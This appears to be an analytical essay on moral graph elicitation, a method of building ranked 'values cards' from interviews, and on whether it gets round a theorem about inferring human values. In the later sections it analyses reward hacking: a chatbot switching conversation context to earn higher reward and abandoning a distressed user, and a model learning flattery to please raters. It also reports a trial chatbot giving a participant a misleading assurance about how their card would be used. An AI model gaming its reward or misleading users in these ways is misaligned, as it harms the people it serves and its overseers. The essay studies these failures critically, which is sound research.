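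The example also shows how much a participant's judgment can depend on the story. The parent in the scenario asked about a boy who will not do his homework, but the narrator describes their own motivation in a subject they already liked. By the definition, the move is a gain in wisdom only if discipline is no longer needed, and the narrator simply says it wasn't. A participant could agree that the narrator had become wiser and still think that a ten-year-old needs some discipline to do his homework.

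### From verdicts to arrows

Each participant reads three stories that the software selects for their similarity to the participant's own card. The participant sees both cards next to the story and answers yes, no or not sure when asked whether the person in it became wiser. A majority of yes answers adds an arrow pointing to the wiser card.

The Meaning Alignment Institute describes a stricter rule in its earlier report. Participants could also answer that the two values were unrelated or parallel. The team discarded an arrow if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers were too scattered. Of 71 possible arrows with enough votes to consider, it discarded only two for disagreement about the direction. The total of 71 is hard to reconcile with the 100 arrows that Klingefjord and colleagues later counted in the same trial, but both documents report that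 open disagreement was rare.

Neither rule requires agreement between political camps, but the institute searched the data for cases where a Republican and a Democrat had backed different values and agreed that a third was wiser than either, and it reports many. The method is supposed to handle real conflicts this way, by finding a third value that balances the two. Many apparent conflicts should already have disappeared by this stage, because the interview has replaced a slogan with a value or because the two values belong to different contexts. If a conflict remains and nobody can find a third value, the graph contains no recommendation on that point and the model has to use its own discretion.

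### Ranking the cards

Each arrow compares only two cards, but a model answering a question has to select from many. Klingefjord and colleagues therefore rank the cards in each context with PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to order web pages, treating arrows as links. A card scores well if many arrows point to it, and better if those arrows come from cards that also score well.

The Meaning Alignment Institute explains the reasoning with an example of three people. Alice thinks Betty's value is more comprehensive than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's. Alice has in effect said that Betty is wise about this subject, and Betty defers to Carla, so it seems fair to count Alice's vote towards Carla's value too. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling an unusual job by asking everyone for the best person they know and then following the referrals.

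Suppose participants compared four cards and judged A wiser than both B and C, and D wiser than A. The arrows then run from B and C to A, and from A to D. Someone wandering around this graph follows an arrow with probability 0.85 at each step and otherwise jumps to a card at random. From D, which has no arrow leading out, they always jump to a random card (possibly D again), which is how the software library NetworkX treats dead ends by default. A card's score is the share of time they spend on it in the long run.

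Random jumps give every card the same basic share, x. Cards B and C get nothing else. Card A also receives 0.85 of the score of B and of C, and D receives 0.85 of the score of A:

| Card | Arrows pointing to it | Score in terms of x | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | x + 0.85 × 2.7x = 3.295x | 0.41 |
| A | 2 | x + 0.85 × 2x = 2.7x | 0.34 |
| B | 0 | x | 0.13 |
| C | 0 | x | 0.13 |

The four scores must add up to 1, so 7.995x = 1 and x is about 0.125. Card D wins, although A has twice as many direct votes.

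The figure of 0.85, known as the damping factor, is a convention. Boldi, Santini and Vigna, in *PageRank as a Function of the Damping Factor*, call the choice "eminently empirical" and note that most people still use the value Google's founders suggested. The choice matters here because D beats A only if the damping factor is above 0.5. At 0.85, D would stay ahead until seven cards pointed to A. In its first design, the institute included a similar setting for how far up the chain of wiser values to go, and presented it as a trade-off. A low setting keeps to what people voted for directly, while a high one may lead to wiser values that fewer people would have chosen themselves.

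PageRank can also give the top score to a value that majorities judged less wise than two others. Suppose participants also judged a fifth card, E, wiser than A. Card A would then split the score it passes on between D and E. Those two would score 0.24 each, while A would score 0.30 and be the recommended value. Web pages do not raise this problem, because linking to another page does not imply that the linking page is worse.

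Following a chain of arrows also assumes that wisdom judgments are transitive: if A is wiser than B and D is wiser than A, then D is wiser than B. The definition makes this plausible for a single person in a single context, because a value that makes A redundant should also cover whatever A took over from B. But different people judge each arrow, after reading different stories. Klingefjord and colleagues think the assumption holds for at least one step and want more research on longer chains.

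If the arrows run in a circle, there is no wisest card. The institute expected this mainly when groups are fighting over power and each side insists that its own value is more comprehensive. It planned to remove the arrows involved and leave the dispute to another procedure, such as voting.

### The trial with 500 Americans

OpenAI funded the trial through a grant programme for democratic input to AI. The team recruited participants through Prolific, a website for finding research subjects, to match the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Participants used a web application and took a median of 15 minutes. The resulting moral graph had 85 cards and 100 arrows. Klingefjord and colleagues left about 4% of conflicts unresolved because no balancing value settled them. They also found one small cycle and ignored its arrows.

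The small number of cycles among 100 arrows suggests that the answers were fairly consistent, but the graph is also sparse, which leaves few opportunities for cycles to form. If 500 people read three stories each, they gave at most 1,500 verdicts, an average of at most 15 per arrow. There are 3,570 ways to pair 85 cards, so participants never compared most of the pairs.

Some of the arrows form chains. In one, the least wise option was to give users a bulleted list of diverse viewpoints, which the Meaning Alignment Institute says ChatGPT often did at the time. Participants thought it wiser to help people find human mentors or explore the options, and wiser still to help them think critically about the different perspectives. In the abortion scenario, participants thought it better to help a confused person engage with their confusion than to help them follow their intuition.

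The team also checked whether the ranking could pick out expertise. They used a prompt to find 60 conversations in which a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value, Informed Autonomy, came up in 22% of these conversations. As the graph gained arrows, this card rose to the top by PageRank but fell slightly when the team counted only direct votes. The ranking was designed to have this effect, but this is one card in one scenario, and personal experience is only a rough stand-in for expertise.

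Another check tested whether the cards apply beyond the scenario they came from. Participants saw six cards, some from their own scenario and some from the other two, and selected those that would be wise to apply in their own. They selected 38.2% of the cards they saw from their own scenario and 38.3% of those from the others. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalise. However, the software had chosen all six for their similarity to the participant's own card, so the cards from other scenarios already resembled something the participant cared about. The two figures would also be this close if the cards were so general that the scenario hardly mattered.

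### What a model would do with the graph

Moral graph elicitation ends with the graph, and using the winning values to write or select a chatbot's replies is a separate step, as Edelman and colleagues point out. Klingefjord and colleagues sketch two ways to train a model on these values. In one, software identifies the context of a conversation and looks up the highest-ranked card for it. People or a language model then rate how well possible replies follow the card's attentional policies. This process repeats at every turn, since a user who began by asking for advice may be in distress a few messages later. The other way is to write a reply for each relevant card and train a reward model, a system that learns to score replies, to prefer those based on wiser cards.

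They also tried the cards without training a model on them. One of them played a parent whose child hates taking the drug Ritalin, and GPT-4 looked up suitable cards before each reply. None of the three scenarios was about medication, so the conversation is a small sign that the cards can help in new situations.

Either way of training would produce a reward function, but a moral graph is not one yet. It ranks things to consider. It doesn't measure how much better one reply is than another, or how well a particular reply serves the girl or the parent, so whoever rates the replies has to judge that.

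## The case that asking people avoids the problem

On the sidestep reading, the 2018 theorem can be true without applying to moral graph elicitation, because participants say what they value and then check the card that records it.

### Asking instead of guessing

Klingefjord and colleagues prefer a readable "snapshot" of people's values to "black box" approaches mainly for practical reasons. When an AI infers a reward function from behaviour, nobody can read the result, so people discover that it doesn't match their real values only when the AI does something unexpected. With a moral graph, someone who dislikes a chatbot's answer should be able to find the values card behind it, see which context it belongs to and trace it back to the participants who produced it.

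Alice's poker hand suggests a deeper reason to ask. Her call doesn't show whether she is playing for money or for love, but knowing whether she attended to her cards or to Bob's confidence would. Attentional policies are facts about what a person attends to, so asking Alice what she was paying attention to could reveal something that watching the hand never would. Asking her also helps with the labelling problem, because she can answer in words like "my kings" or "how sure he looked", while a brain scan would show patterns without names.

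However, Armstrong and Mindermann count speech as action, so a person's policy already includes everything they would say to any interviewer. Suppose Alice says she was looking at her cards. She may have been, because she wanted to win. She may be in love with Bob and unwilling to tell a chatbot. Or she may sincerely believe that she plays for money and be wrong about herself. These explanations pair different reward functions with different planners but all predict the same answer, so the theorem applies to interviews as well as to other behavior.

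Asking people about their values does change the assumption an AI needs. If it learns values by watching people, it must assume something about how rational they are in everything they do. Learning from an interview requires the narrower assumption that people describe their values honestly and accurately when a chatbot questions them in this way. Researchers can test part of this by checking whether people who say they look for something do look for it when they choose. But no such test could show that Alice's attention to her cards expresses what matters to her and isn't just a habit she would be better off without. The chatbot deals with this by asking whether the attentional policy matters for its own sake, but the answer is also behaviour that has to be interpreted.

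The interviews also involve a more ordinary kind of guessing. One participant began by saying that the Christian girl should do what Jesus would want and not have the abortion. After several more questions, the chatbot drafted a card called Religious Adherence, about helping users follow their religious beliefs. The participant approved it for Christians but objected that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate the participant's own. The chatbot replied that the card was only about its conversations with this participant. The participant still agreed "only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked them for submitting their value.

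The card in the published transcript has no such restriction, and the chatbot's assurance was misleading because the trial pooled everyone's cards in one graph. The language model guessed what lay behind the participant's words, and the participant said the guess was partly wrong. The model had better evidence than an AI that only watches people, and the participant could object, but the objection didn't change the card.

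Edelman and colleagues, who include the method's designers, make a similar point against researchers who learn people's preferences by asking them to compare options. There are infinitely many comparisons to ask about, so choosing the questions requires a theory of what values are. To find out whether someone values integrity, an interviewer has to ask about things like keeping a promise under pressure, and only someone who already has the concept of integrity would think to ask. Edelman and colleagues want researchers to acknowledge that they depend on such a theory. An interviewer looking for attentional policies depends on one just as much.

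### Setting a standard instead of discovering one

A stronger version of the sidestep reading drops the idea that the interviews discover anything hidden. In a mayoral election, whoever gets the most votes becomes mayor, so the officials counting them don't need to infer whom the town secretly wants. A moral graph could work the same way, as a collective decision about how a chatbot should behave. The participants' answers would settle the matter because people had agreed to let them, and nobody would claim to have found anyone's true reward function.

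Klingefjord and colleagues lean toward this view when they complain that research on choosing an AI's objective rarely considers legitimacy. They think the people who use these systems should broadly endorse the objective, so how we choose it matters as well as whether it is good. Their interview question also fits this view because it is about what ChatGPT should consider in a reply, and so about a chatbot's job rather than everything the participant cares about.

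The fullest support for this position comes from *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, in which Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles and negotiated by the people affected. In their view, researchers often misdescribe what they already do. Someone who rates a chatbot's replies is usually judging whether a reply is good of its kind, for example whether it follows the instructions, so the ratings are evidence about a standard for replies rather than about what would be best for the rater, all things considered.

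Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose AI assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant, who is uncertain about what a person wants, respects their values and might refuse to harm others on their behalf. They name moral graph elicitation as one of several methods that already take steps toward this ideal, but say these methods suit only one type of AI system so far and lack a general theory. Zhi-Xuan and one of those colleagues, Matija Franklin, later wrote *Full-Stack Alignment* with the method's designers. It describes their shared approach as "still mostly theoretical".

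Treating the graph as a decision does avoid the theorem, but people can choose badly even by a fair procedure, as when they elect a bad mayor. If the graph is correct simply because participants chose it, we cannot infer from its correctness whether a system far more capable than humans could safely optimise for it, which was the point of ambitious value learning. Klingefjord and colleagues do not seem willing to accept this limitation. They also say that their cards are "much closer" to what we really care about than goals or preferences are. The procedure could get this wrong, so they again need evidence of what people really care about, and the theorem applies to that evidence.

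When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss the theorem directly, they propose assuming that people are resource-rational, meaning that they make good use of limited time and computing power. They do not suggest that asking people gets around the theorem. An AI with this assumption would explain many mistakes as sensible shortcuts and give more weight to decisions that someone had thought about for longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the assumption may succeed where a preference for simplicity fails, and they say its appeal is partly normative, because it is a way of trying to make sense of people as rational. It is unclear whether it would exclude the greedy pair, in which a person wants to do exactly what they do and needs almost no planning to do it. Either way, it is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann said someone would have to add.

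### Leaving some values unranked

One can also argue for the sidestep reading from the form of the output. Shah's version of ambitious value learning needs one utility function that covers every possible future. A moral graph has arrows between only some pairs of cards, and only in some contexts. When participants saw no gain in wisdom between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment, the graph left the two unranked.

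Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that such gaps can accurately reflect what people value. Their example is someone who must either stay in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may have no preference between the options and still not find them equally good. If the options were equally good, an extra $100 for staying would settle the matter, but it probably wouldn't. An AI that put both options on a single scale might steer the person towards one of them before they had formed a preference.

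Many alignment researchers have assumed that a sufficiently advanced AI could not have gaps like this in its preferences, because someone could exploit them. Suppose the would-be emigrant swaps staying for moving, since they don't consider moving worse. They then swap moving for staying with a $100 fee, since they can't rank those two either. They are back where they started but have lost $100. Decision theorists call this a money pump. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the philosopher Elliott Thornley's reply that an agent can protect itself by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. The emigrant turned down staying without a fee, so they refuse to stay with one and lose no money, even though their preferences still have the gap.

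Shah had a different reason to doubt that a capable AI must maximise a utility function in any worrying sense. His sequence, *Value Learning*, covers the difficulty of finding the right utility function and then turns to why anyone thought an AI needed one. Almost any behaviour maximises some utility function. An agent that never does anything, for instance, maximises a function that gives the highest score to doing nothing. So even if we know that an advanced AI will maximise utility, we can infer very little about what it will do, and we can't conclude that it must pursue some goal across all possible futures. If developers can build capable systems without such a goal, they don't need the function that ambitious value learning was supposed to provide.

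These arguments show that an AI need not be a global maximiser. Whether a particular AI becomes one depends on how its developers train it, and the plans for moral graphs point towards a global maximiser. Klingefjord and colleagues want developers to turn the graph into an objective function, and their methods for doing this fill in the gaps that participants left.

PageRank does so first. Suppose that one context contains only the three parenting cards, and that the only arrow runs from discipline to curiosity. With the usual damping factor, the scores are:

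| Card | Score |
|---|---|
| Igniting Curiosity | 0.48 |
| Inspiring Discipline | 0.26 |
| Healthy family environment | 0.26 |

The ranking now puts curiosity above family, although participants declined to rank the two, and ties family with discipline, although nothing in this small graph compares them. A reward model would also impose an order on replies where the graph has no arrow, since it gives each reply a single number and training then pushes the chatbot towards higher numbers. To leave these pairs unranked, developers would have to handle them separately, perhaps by having the chatbot lay out the considerations and let the user choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect a good assistant to do this with hard choices.

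Leaving values unranked also doesn't get around the theorem. A planner that ignores its input can ignore a partial ordering as easily as a reward function, so any partial ordering of values fits any behaviour. More flexible ways of representing values can even make the problem worse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. Perhaps they like apples more, but a utility function that can depend on the whole sequence could also give a score of 1 to exactly that sequence. The case for incomplete values therefore gives a reason to want less than a complete utility function, but no method for learning the part that is wanted.

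### Contexts as a limit on optimisation

Klingefjord and colleagues also rely on contexts to limit over-optimisation. In their trial, the context was the user's question, but it could be any stretch of a conversation or of an agent's actions. The context may change many times in one conversation, so a model is less likely to push any single value to an extreme. For example, a chatbot that helps a parent to encourage curiosity would stop prioritising curiosity once the parent became distressed.

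This works only if the model takes the context as given. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a reward function R(s, c), which scores the current state s according to the current context c. A system that maximises the total, R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + …, has an incentive to get into high-reward contexts and stay there.

For example, suppose that good replies to a distressed user score 0.4 each, because such conversations are hard, while good replies about a hobby score 0.9. Over ten replies, a chatbot that stays with the user's distress scores 4. If it spends two replies changing the subject and scores nothing for them, it scores 8 × 0.9 = 7.2. It may follow the relevant card perfectly in all eight hobby replies and still have abandoned someone who needed help. In Klingefjord and colleagues' demonstration, a language model worked out the context from the text of the conversation, so changing the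 text could be enough, even without cheering the user up.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a system that ranks outcomes only when they involve the same sequence of contexts. It would not rank a conversation about distress against one about hobbies, so it would have no incentive to turn one into the other. Moral graphs suit this proposal quite well, because their arrows never run between contexts. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to build such preferences into an AI at scale. A simpler safeguard would be to score each reply by itself and give the chatbot no credit for later ones. One of the training methods Klingefjord and colleagues sketch comes close to this, and it may be enough for a chatbot. It would be harder to apply to an agent that must plan many steps ahead.

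Within a single context, the LessWrong commenter's objection about manipulation still applies. Under the Igniting Curiosity card, a chatbot should attend to moments when the user's eyes light up with interest. If training strongly rewarded replies that people rated highly on this card, the chatbot would learn to produce whatever looks like curiosity to a rater, perhaps through flattery or sensational claims. Edelman and colleagues report that current models learn to please users in this way.

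Klingefjord and colleagues also argue that over-optimisation is dangerous mainly because goals and preferences are only proxies for what we care about, and that their cards are closer proxies. A better proxy can probably withstand more optimisation before it fails. But the model would be optimising someone's rating of how well a reply follows the card, and that rating would still be a proxy even if the card were perfect.

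The commenter, otherwise enthusiastic about the work, credited its mildness to the language model, which can follow a card in moderation because it learned from ordinary human writing. If the commenter is right, the card format mainly determines how much moral thinking people do openly and how much they leave to the model's common sense, which nobody can inspect. The Ritalin conversation is consistent with this, since GPT-4 only read the cards before replying and was not trained to score well on them.

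The snapshot still offers some protection despite the commenter's objection. If people fix the cards before training begins, an AI cannot raise its score by changing what those people value. But Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a superintelligence will add values and arrows for people to check, which would let it influence its own target.

Direct evidence would have to come from a model trained hard on a moral graph. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B* (2024) comes closest, but it learned from synthetic conversations, and a language model chose the attentional policies for them. The institute has also listed a project to train a model on a large synthetic moral graph, but there appears to be no published model trained on a graph that people built.

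### Following instructions first

Some people who work on alignment would rather avoid value learning, at least for now. They want AI systems to follow instructions, and they would leave the question of values until much more capable systems can help to answer it. Their main argument is that a new instruction can correct an AI's misunderstanding of the last one, whereas an AI that pursues values will keep pursuing them even if its developers got them slightly wrong. That error may grow as the AI learns more and meets new situations. Supporters of this view also expect developers to choose obedient systems anyway, because obedience keeps the developers in charge.

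Klingefjord and colleagues reply that even a perfectly obedient model can cause great harm. For example, a model may faithfully help someone persuade people to vote for a political party. Competing with other campaigns, it may develop persuasion methods so powerful that they damage everyone's ability to work out what is true. In the *Wise AI* proposal, Klingefjord compares replacing human decision-makers with such systems to introducing "intelligent and obedient 'sociopaths'". People sometimes refuse terrible orders, including orders to launch nuclear missiles, and an institution staffed by obedient machines would lose that protection.

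The two sides worry about different failures, and which one matters more depends on how much power the AI has. A developer who can retrain a chatbot or switch it off can fix a flawed moral graph, but perhaps nobody could correct a superintelligence that adopted the same graph as its final objective. This suggests combining the approaches, so that an AI accepts correction from the people responsible for it and uses a moral graph for questions that their instructions leave open. The graph would then not have to be safe to maximise, so the combination would sidestep the ambitious plan's scope.

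Following instructions still requires some understanding of what people value. The parent in the trial asked how to make a ten-year-old behave properly, and an AI that took this literally might suggest frightening him. To see that this is a bad answer, the AI needs some idea of what the parent cares about, which it has to infer from the parent's words and other behaviour. Its first guess can be wrong, as long as the parent can notice the mistake and say so.

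## The case that wisdom judgments supply the missing assumptions

An AI that interprets a parent's request needs some rule for inferring values from words. Armstrong, who co-authored the theorem, was already looking for such rules in 2017, before the theorem appeared at NeurIPS. Anyone who reads moral graph elicitation as a revival of value learning can therefore compare it with what he thought should come next.

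### Assumptions that define a person's values

In *Normative assumptions*, a 2017 post, Armstrong describes two ways to think about a normative assumption. It can be an extra update that changes the probabilities of two decompositions after an observation has already changed them in the usual way, or it can be an adjustment to their prior probabilities. The two are mathematically equivalent, though one may be much easier to compute.

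Armstrong goes further. Since no observation can support the normative assumptions we use to infer a person's true reward function, he argues that they are "part of the procedure that defines this reward" rather than a means of discovering it. People who make different assumptions therefore define a person's values differently, and there is no hidden quantity that one of them has estimated better. We can use only our own judgment to decide whether a definition is good.

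This view has a drawback if some moral facts don't depend on anyone's judgment. A commenter on Armstrong's 2019 post *A theory of human values*, which developed the idea, feared a terrible outcome if one moral theory turned out to be true after AI systems had locked in something else. Armstrong replied that he would defer to a moral theory if someone gave compelling reasons for it, but thought this very unlikely. He was aiming for an adequate account of a person's preferences because he doubted that an optimal one exists. Klingefjord and colleagues are in a similar position because their definition of "wiser" doesn't rely on a final moral standard either.

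### The sword and the iPhone

Armstrong's example of a normative assumption is that expressions of regret reveal what people value. In the scenario, someone has an equal chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. They say "I'm happy with my gift" if they get the sword and "I'm unhappy with my gift" if they get the phone. Armstrong considers only two planners, a fully rational one and a fully anti-rational one that always picks the action with the lowest reward.

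The reward function has four parts:

- α is the extra reward for getting the sword rather than the phone.
- β is the extra reward for saying "happy" rather than "unhappy", whatever the gift.
- γ is added to β if the gift was the sword.
- δ is added to β if the gift was the phone.

The last three are there because a person might enjoy saying certain words for reasons unrelated to the gift. A rational person says "happy" after getting the sword only if β + γ is at least 0, and "unhappy" after getting the phone only if β + δ is at most 0. For an anti-rational person, both inequalities are reversed. Neither condition includes α, so we can't infer which gift a person values from what they say.

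If we assume the regret is accurate, α must be positive and the person values the sword. But they could still be anti-rational, in which case they want the sword, want to lie about it, and are so bad at lying that they tell the truth.

Armstrong then lets the person do something that raises or lowers their chance of getting the sword. If they try to get it and are later happy to have it, they seem to be rational. There are now two decisions, so a person could be rational about pursuing gifts and anti-rational about speaking, or the reverse. But these mixed planners are more complicated, so a preference for simplicity counts against them, especially if the person behaves consistently in many versions of the experiment. This matters for the revival reading because simplicity alone could not distinguish a reward function from its exact negative, but it can help once a single assumption fixes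 which gift the person wants.

Regret is not always accurate. The person may be thanking a beloved but formal relative who has just given them the phone. Everyone understands that such thanks are weak evidence, but a rule that covered all such situations would be long and complicated, so simplicity would help much less. One commenter also imagined a person who regrets every choice, so that their regret is no evidence of what they prefer.

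### Choosing the categories before asking

Regret is only one of the things people express, so an AI could instead learn from everything people say about their values. Armstrong considered this in a follow-up post in November 2017 and objected that people lie, leave things out and misjudge themselves, and that the obvious way to check their statements relies on more statements. Suppose researchers train an AI to spot lies using a database of statements that people have labelled true or false. The labels are statements too, so someone who is wrong when they say "I am not racist" may be just as wrong when they label that statement true. If other people do the labelling, the labels will reflect those people's biases.

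Moral graph elicitation accumulates answers in this way. Participants approved their own cards, other participants judged the moves between cards, and at the end the researchers asked people whether their card's position was fair.

Armstrong didn't think anyone could avoid relying on human answers, since all training data comes from people in some form. He proposed that people first choose the main emotions and narratives they care about and train the AI to recognise these roughly. The AI would then read many answers and ask its own questions, using these categories to interpret the answers and decide which to trust. He suspected this would be more stable than letting the AI find its own categories.

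Armstrong used anchoring, the effect behind the social security number experiment, to explain why categories matter. Almost everyone calls it a bias when an irrelevant number changes what people offer for a product. If the seller compliments some buyers and insults others, and the flattered buyers offer more, this seems less clearly irrational. If the exchange is also broadcast to the world, paying more after a compliment seems perfectly reasonable to him. The buyers' behaviour is much the same in all three cases, but we judge it differently because we think pride and reputation matter to people and random numbers don't. As a commenter pointed out, someone could in principle enjoy being anchored and pay extra for the pleasure, so to call anchoring a bias, we need an account of the sorts of things people care about.

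A values card is an account of this kind. Klingefjord and colleagues defined what counts as a value before the first interview, and the chatbot uses that definition to interpret whatever participants say, including slogans. The "wiser" test adds a second category, for relations between values, that is more specific than general approval.

The fit with Armstrong's remedy is good but incomplete. Armstrong wanted the AI to use the categories to decide which answers to believe, whereas the software counts every yes equally, whatever the participant meant by it. Klingefjord and colleagues write the transition stories to suggest the intended kind of gain, but acknowledge that this is "no guarantee" that participants understand "wiser" in the same way. Armstrong's remedy also doesn't specify who should choose the categories. In the trial, the research team chose them.

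### Armstrong's later theory

By December 2018, Armstrong had concluded that such assumptions needed a theory behind them. In *Why we need a theory of human values*, he imagines a town where every day is either sunny or a snowstorm. Air pressure, wind, cloud and temperature always change together, so you can tell the weather from any one of them. Once it starts to rain, these measures no longer agree. In the same way, people's choices, statements and regrets roughly agree in everyday life, but a powerful AI would take us out of everyday life, and we would want it to if it could, for example, end poverty. If the measures then disagreed, we could not choose between them without defining what they were supposed to measure.

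Wisdom judgments have this problem too. The participants compared ways of answering three ordinary questions, and nobody knows whether their judgments would still match their choices and regrets in a world transformed by AI. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that a moral graph may do poorly in situations very unlike any people have faced, or in which nobody has become wise.

Armstrong also mocks one proposed solution, which is to find the people with the best judgment, work out when they are least biased, present the facts to them impartially and automate the result. "Stop that. It's silly," he writes. This sounds uncomfortably like moral graph elicitation, which uses PageRank to find the values of the wise and a language model to present the choices. But Klingefjord and colleagues also start from a definition of values, which is what Armstrong wanted people to look for instead.

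Armstrong gave his own definition in 2019, in *A theory of human values* and a long research agenda. If the mental model someone uses to think about a situation contains the judgment that one outcome is better than another, or that an action was a mistake, that judgment is by definition one of their basic preferences. Armstrong acknowledges that this is a normative assumption. He also says that it gets around the theorem, because a mental model, like the procedure in Alice's head, is not behaviour. What people say about their preferences is then useful whenever they are likely to be truthful about the model. Interviewing someone about what they attend to could be one way to learn what their model contains.

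The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) presents the agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inferring and people build in the right assumptions. This is still ambitious value learning, because it would produce one utility function for each person.

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes the agenda's raw material as simple statements that A is better than B, each tied to the model the person was using at the time. This looks a lot like a moral graph, where each arrow also compares two things in one context. But the arrows compare values, while Armstrong's basic preferences mostly compare situations. A wisdom judgment is therefore closer to what he calls a meta-preference, a preference about what preferences to have, such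 as wanting to be more generous.

| | Armstrong's 2019 proposals | Moral graph elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a value or preference | A judgment within a person's mental model | Attentional policies that matter to a person for their own sake |
| Whose judgments change the ranking | The person's own | Those of other participants, about a fictional person |
| How the judgments work | They raise or lower the weight of a preference | A majority adds an arrow |
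| Strength | Each preference has a weight | Arrows have no weight |
| Result | A utility function for each person | One graph for everybody |

Armstrong is also stricter about how people are asked. People will endorse almost anything under enough pressure, and even a question can create a preference. So he counts only judgments made in "reasonable" situations, such as answering a short hypothetical question. He is wary of the meta-preference "if a long theory sounds convincing to me, I want to believe it", because it would let a persuasive enough speaker add any value to the result. A transition story is short, but it argues for only one side.

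Because Armstrong uses only a person's own judgments, a selfish person who doesn't want to change gets a selfish utility function. In moral graph elicitation, other people's verdicts can rank that person's value below another. These verdicts may still bear on the 2018 problem, which is about what one particular person values, because Armstrong and Mindermann planned to look for normative assumptions in the judgments of irrationality on which people agree. When most participants say that a stranger became wiser, they may be applying some of the same shared assumptions. On this view, moral graph elicitation collects the assumptions that the theorem shows are missing, and it collects them from ordinary people, one context at a time.

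### The nightly scroller

An example shows how far participants' verdicts can supply the missing assumptions. Suppose Maya scrolls through her phone until 1 a.m. every night. She tells the interviewer that she cares about staying close to her friends, and she approves a values card about connection. She then reads a story about someone who put the phone away and started calling friends, and says that this person became wiser.

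Maya's policy can be decomposed in two ways. In the first, she values connection, but a bad habit keeps her scrolling. In the second, she values both scrolling and saying what sounds wise when asked, so she is perfectly rational because everything she does gets her what she wants.

Suppose that an AI starts by giving each decomposition a probability of 0.5. Both predict every night of scrolling and every one of her answers with certainty. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she values connection is then

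(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5.

It would still be 0.5 after a thousand more nights and a hundred more interviews. Maya's wisdom judgment doesn't change it either, because both decompositions predict that judgment.

Now add the normative assumption that people's considered verdicts about wisdom express what they value, and let it weight the two decompositions 0.9 to 0.1. The probability becomes

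(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

The whole change comes from the assumption. Someone who thinks actions are better evidence than words could reverse the weights and get 0.1 from the same data.

With an ordinary prior, this disagreement would not last. Suppose the first decomposition made certain events three times as likely as the second did. Five independent events of this kind would multiply the odds by 3⁵ = 243, moving a person who started at a probability of 0.1 (odds of 1 to 9) to about 0.96 (odds of 27 to 1). Evidence can correct a bad prior in this way only if the explanations make different predictions. A private interview might change Maya's answer and so count against the second decomposition, but by the theorem, some other planner would make a love of scrolling fit the new answer too.

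The assumption also decides what the AI should do. Suppose that blocking the feed at eleven would be worth 4 to Maya if she values connection and would cost her 6 if she values scrolling:

| Assumption | Probability that she values connection | Expected value of blocking the feed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 |
| Trust her verdicts | 0.9 | 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 3 |
| Trust her actions | 0.1 | 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 6 = −5 |

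The claim that Moral Graph Elicitation revives ambitious value learning is not quite right. When Maya says that the person in the story became wiser, she is making a normative claim, but to an AI her statement is one more piece of behaviour. The AI can learn about her values from it only if someone has already decided to trust judgments of this kind. That decision is the missing assumption, and Maya can't supply it by making more judgments.

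A defender can fairly reply that every proposal of this type works the same way. Armstrong's assumption about regret is a single rule, and the regrets people express fill in the details. "Trust considered verdicts about wisdom" is also a single rule, and participants fill in which values are wiser and in which contexts. This rule is a candidate for the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann said was needed, and it comes close to being as minimal as they hoped. It may still be a bad rule, and whether people's verdicts deserve this trust is partly a question for psychology.

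### What the judgments leave undetermined

Suppose we accept the rule completely, so that Maya certainly values connection more than scrolling. The AI still doesn't know why she scrolls. She may be hooked on the app, in which case blocking it would help. She may wrongly believe that reading her friends' posts keeps her close to them, in which case it would be better to tell her that it doesn't. Or she may come home from work too tired to talk to anybody, in which case she isn't making a mistake and the AI should leave her alone. Likewise, with the sword, trusting the person's regret settled which gift they wanted but not how rational they were.

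A wisdom judgment is about which value to choose by. It doesn't show whether people manage to choose by it, which requires a model of human error. Shah's *Future directions for ambitious value learning* adds an economic argument to Christiano's case for having such a model. If safe systems can't do better than people, economic pressure will probably push developers towards unsafe ones that can. Armstrong's *Ultra-simplified research agenda* describes the missing piece as a human theory of mind, the ability to infer what others want from their actions. People use it by instinct and find it very hard to spell out, so Armstrong expects developers would have to build it into an AI deliberately.

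The interviews could collect some of the missing assumptions. In his 2017 follow-up, Armstrong distinguished regret about how something turned out from regret about one's own decision, as when someone says "I knew it was the wrong decision when I made it!" The second kind is evidence about error. The participant behind the Religious Adherence card gave similar evidence. They recalled thinking they were pregnant in college, at a time when they would have had an abortion, and said they had been scared and "did not fully consider the full outcome" of their actions. The participant was explaining how fear had distorted their judgment, but the finished card doesn't mention fear and lists, among other things, feelings of loyalty and blessing. The interviewer can already ask for a time when participants lived by a value, but asking for a time when they failed to would reveal more about their mistakes.

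For a chatbot, this gap may not matter much. If Maya asks for advice, the chatbot can keep her friendships in mind and ask her why she stays up. The gap matters more for a system that acts without asking, or that has to infer what people want in situations that no card covers.

A moral graph also doesn't record strengths of preference, so nothing in it could replace the made-up 4 and 6 in the table. If scrolling were one of Maya's few pleasures and the possible loss from blocking it were 40 instead of 6, the expected value would be 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 40 = −0.4. The AI should then leave the feed alone, even though its confidence in her verdict is unchanged. An arrow from scrolling to connection would be the same in both cases. The share of participants who vote for an arrow measures how widely people agree, not how much they care, and a card's PageRank score depends only on its position among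 the other cards.

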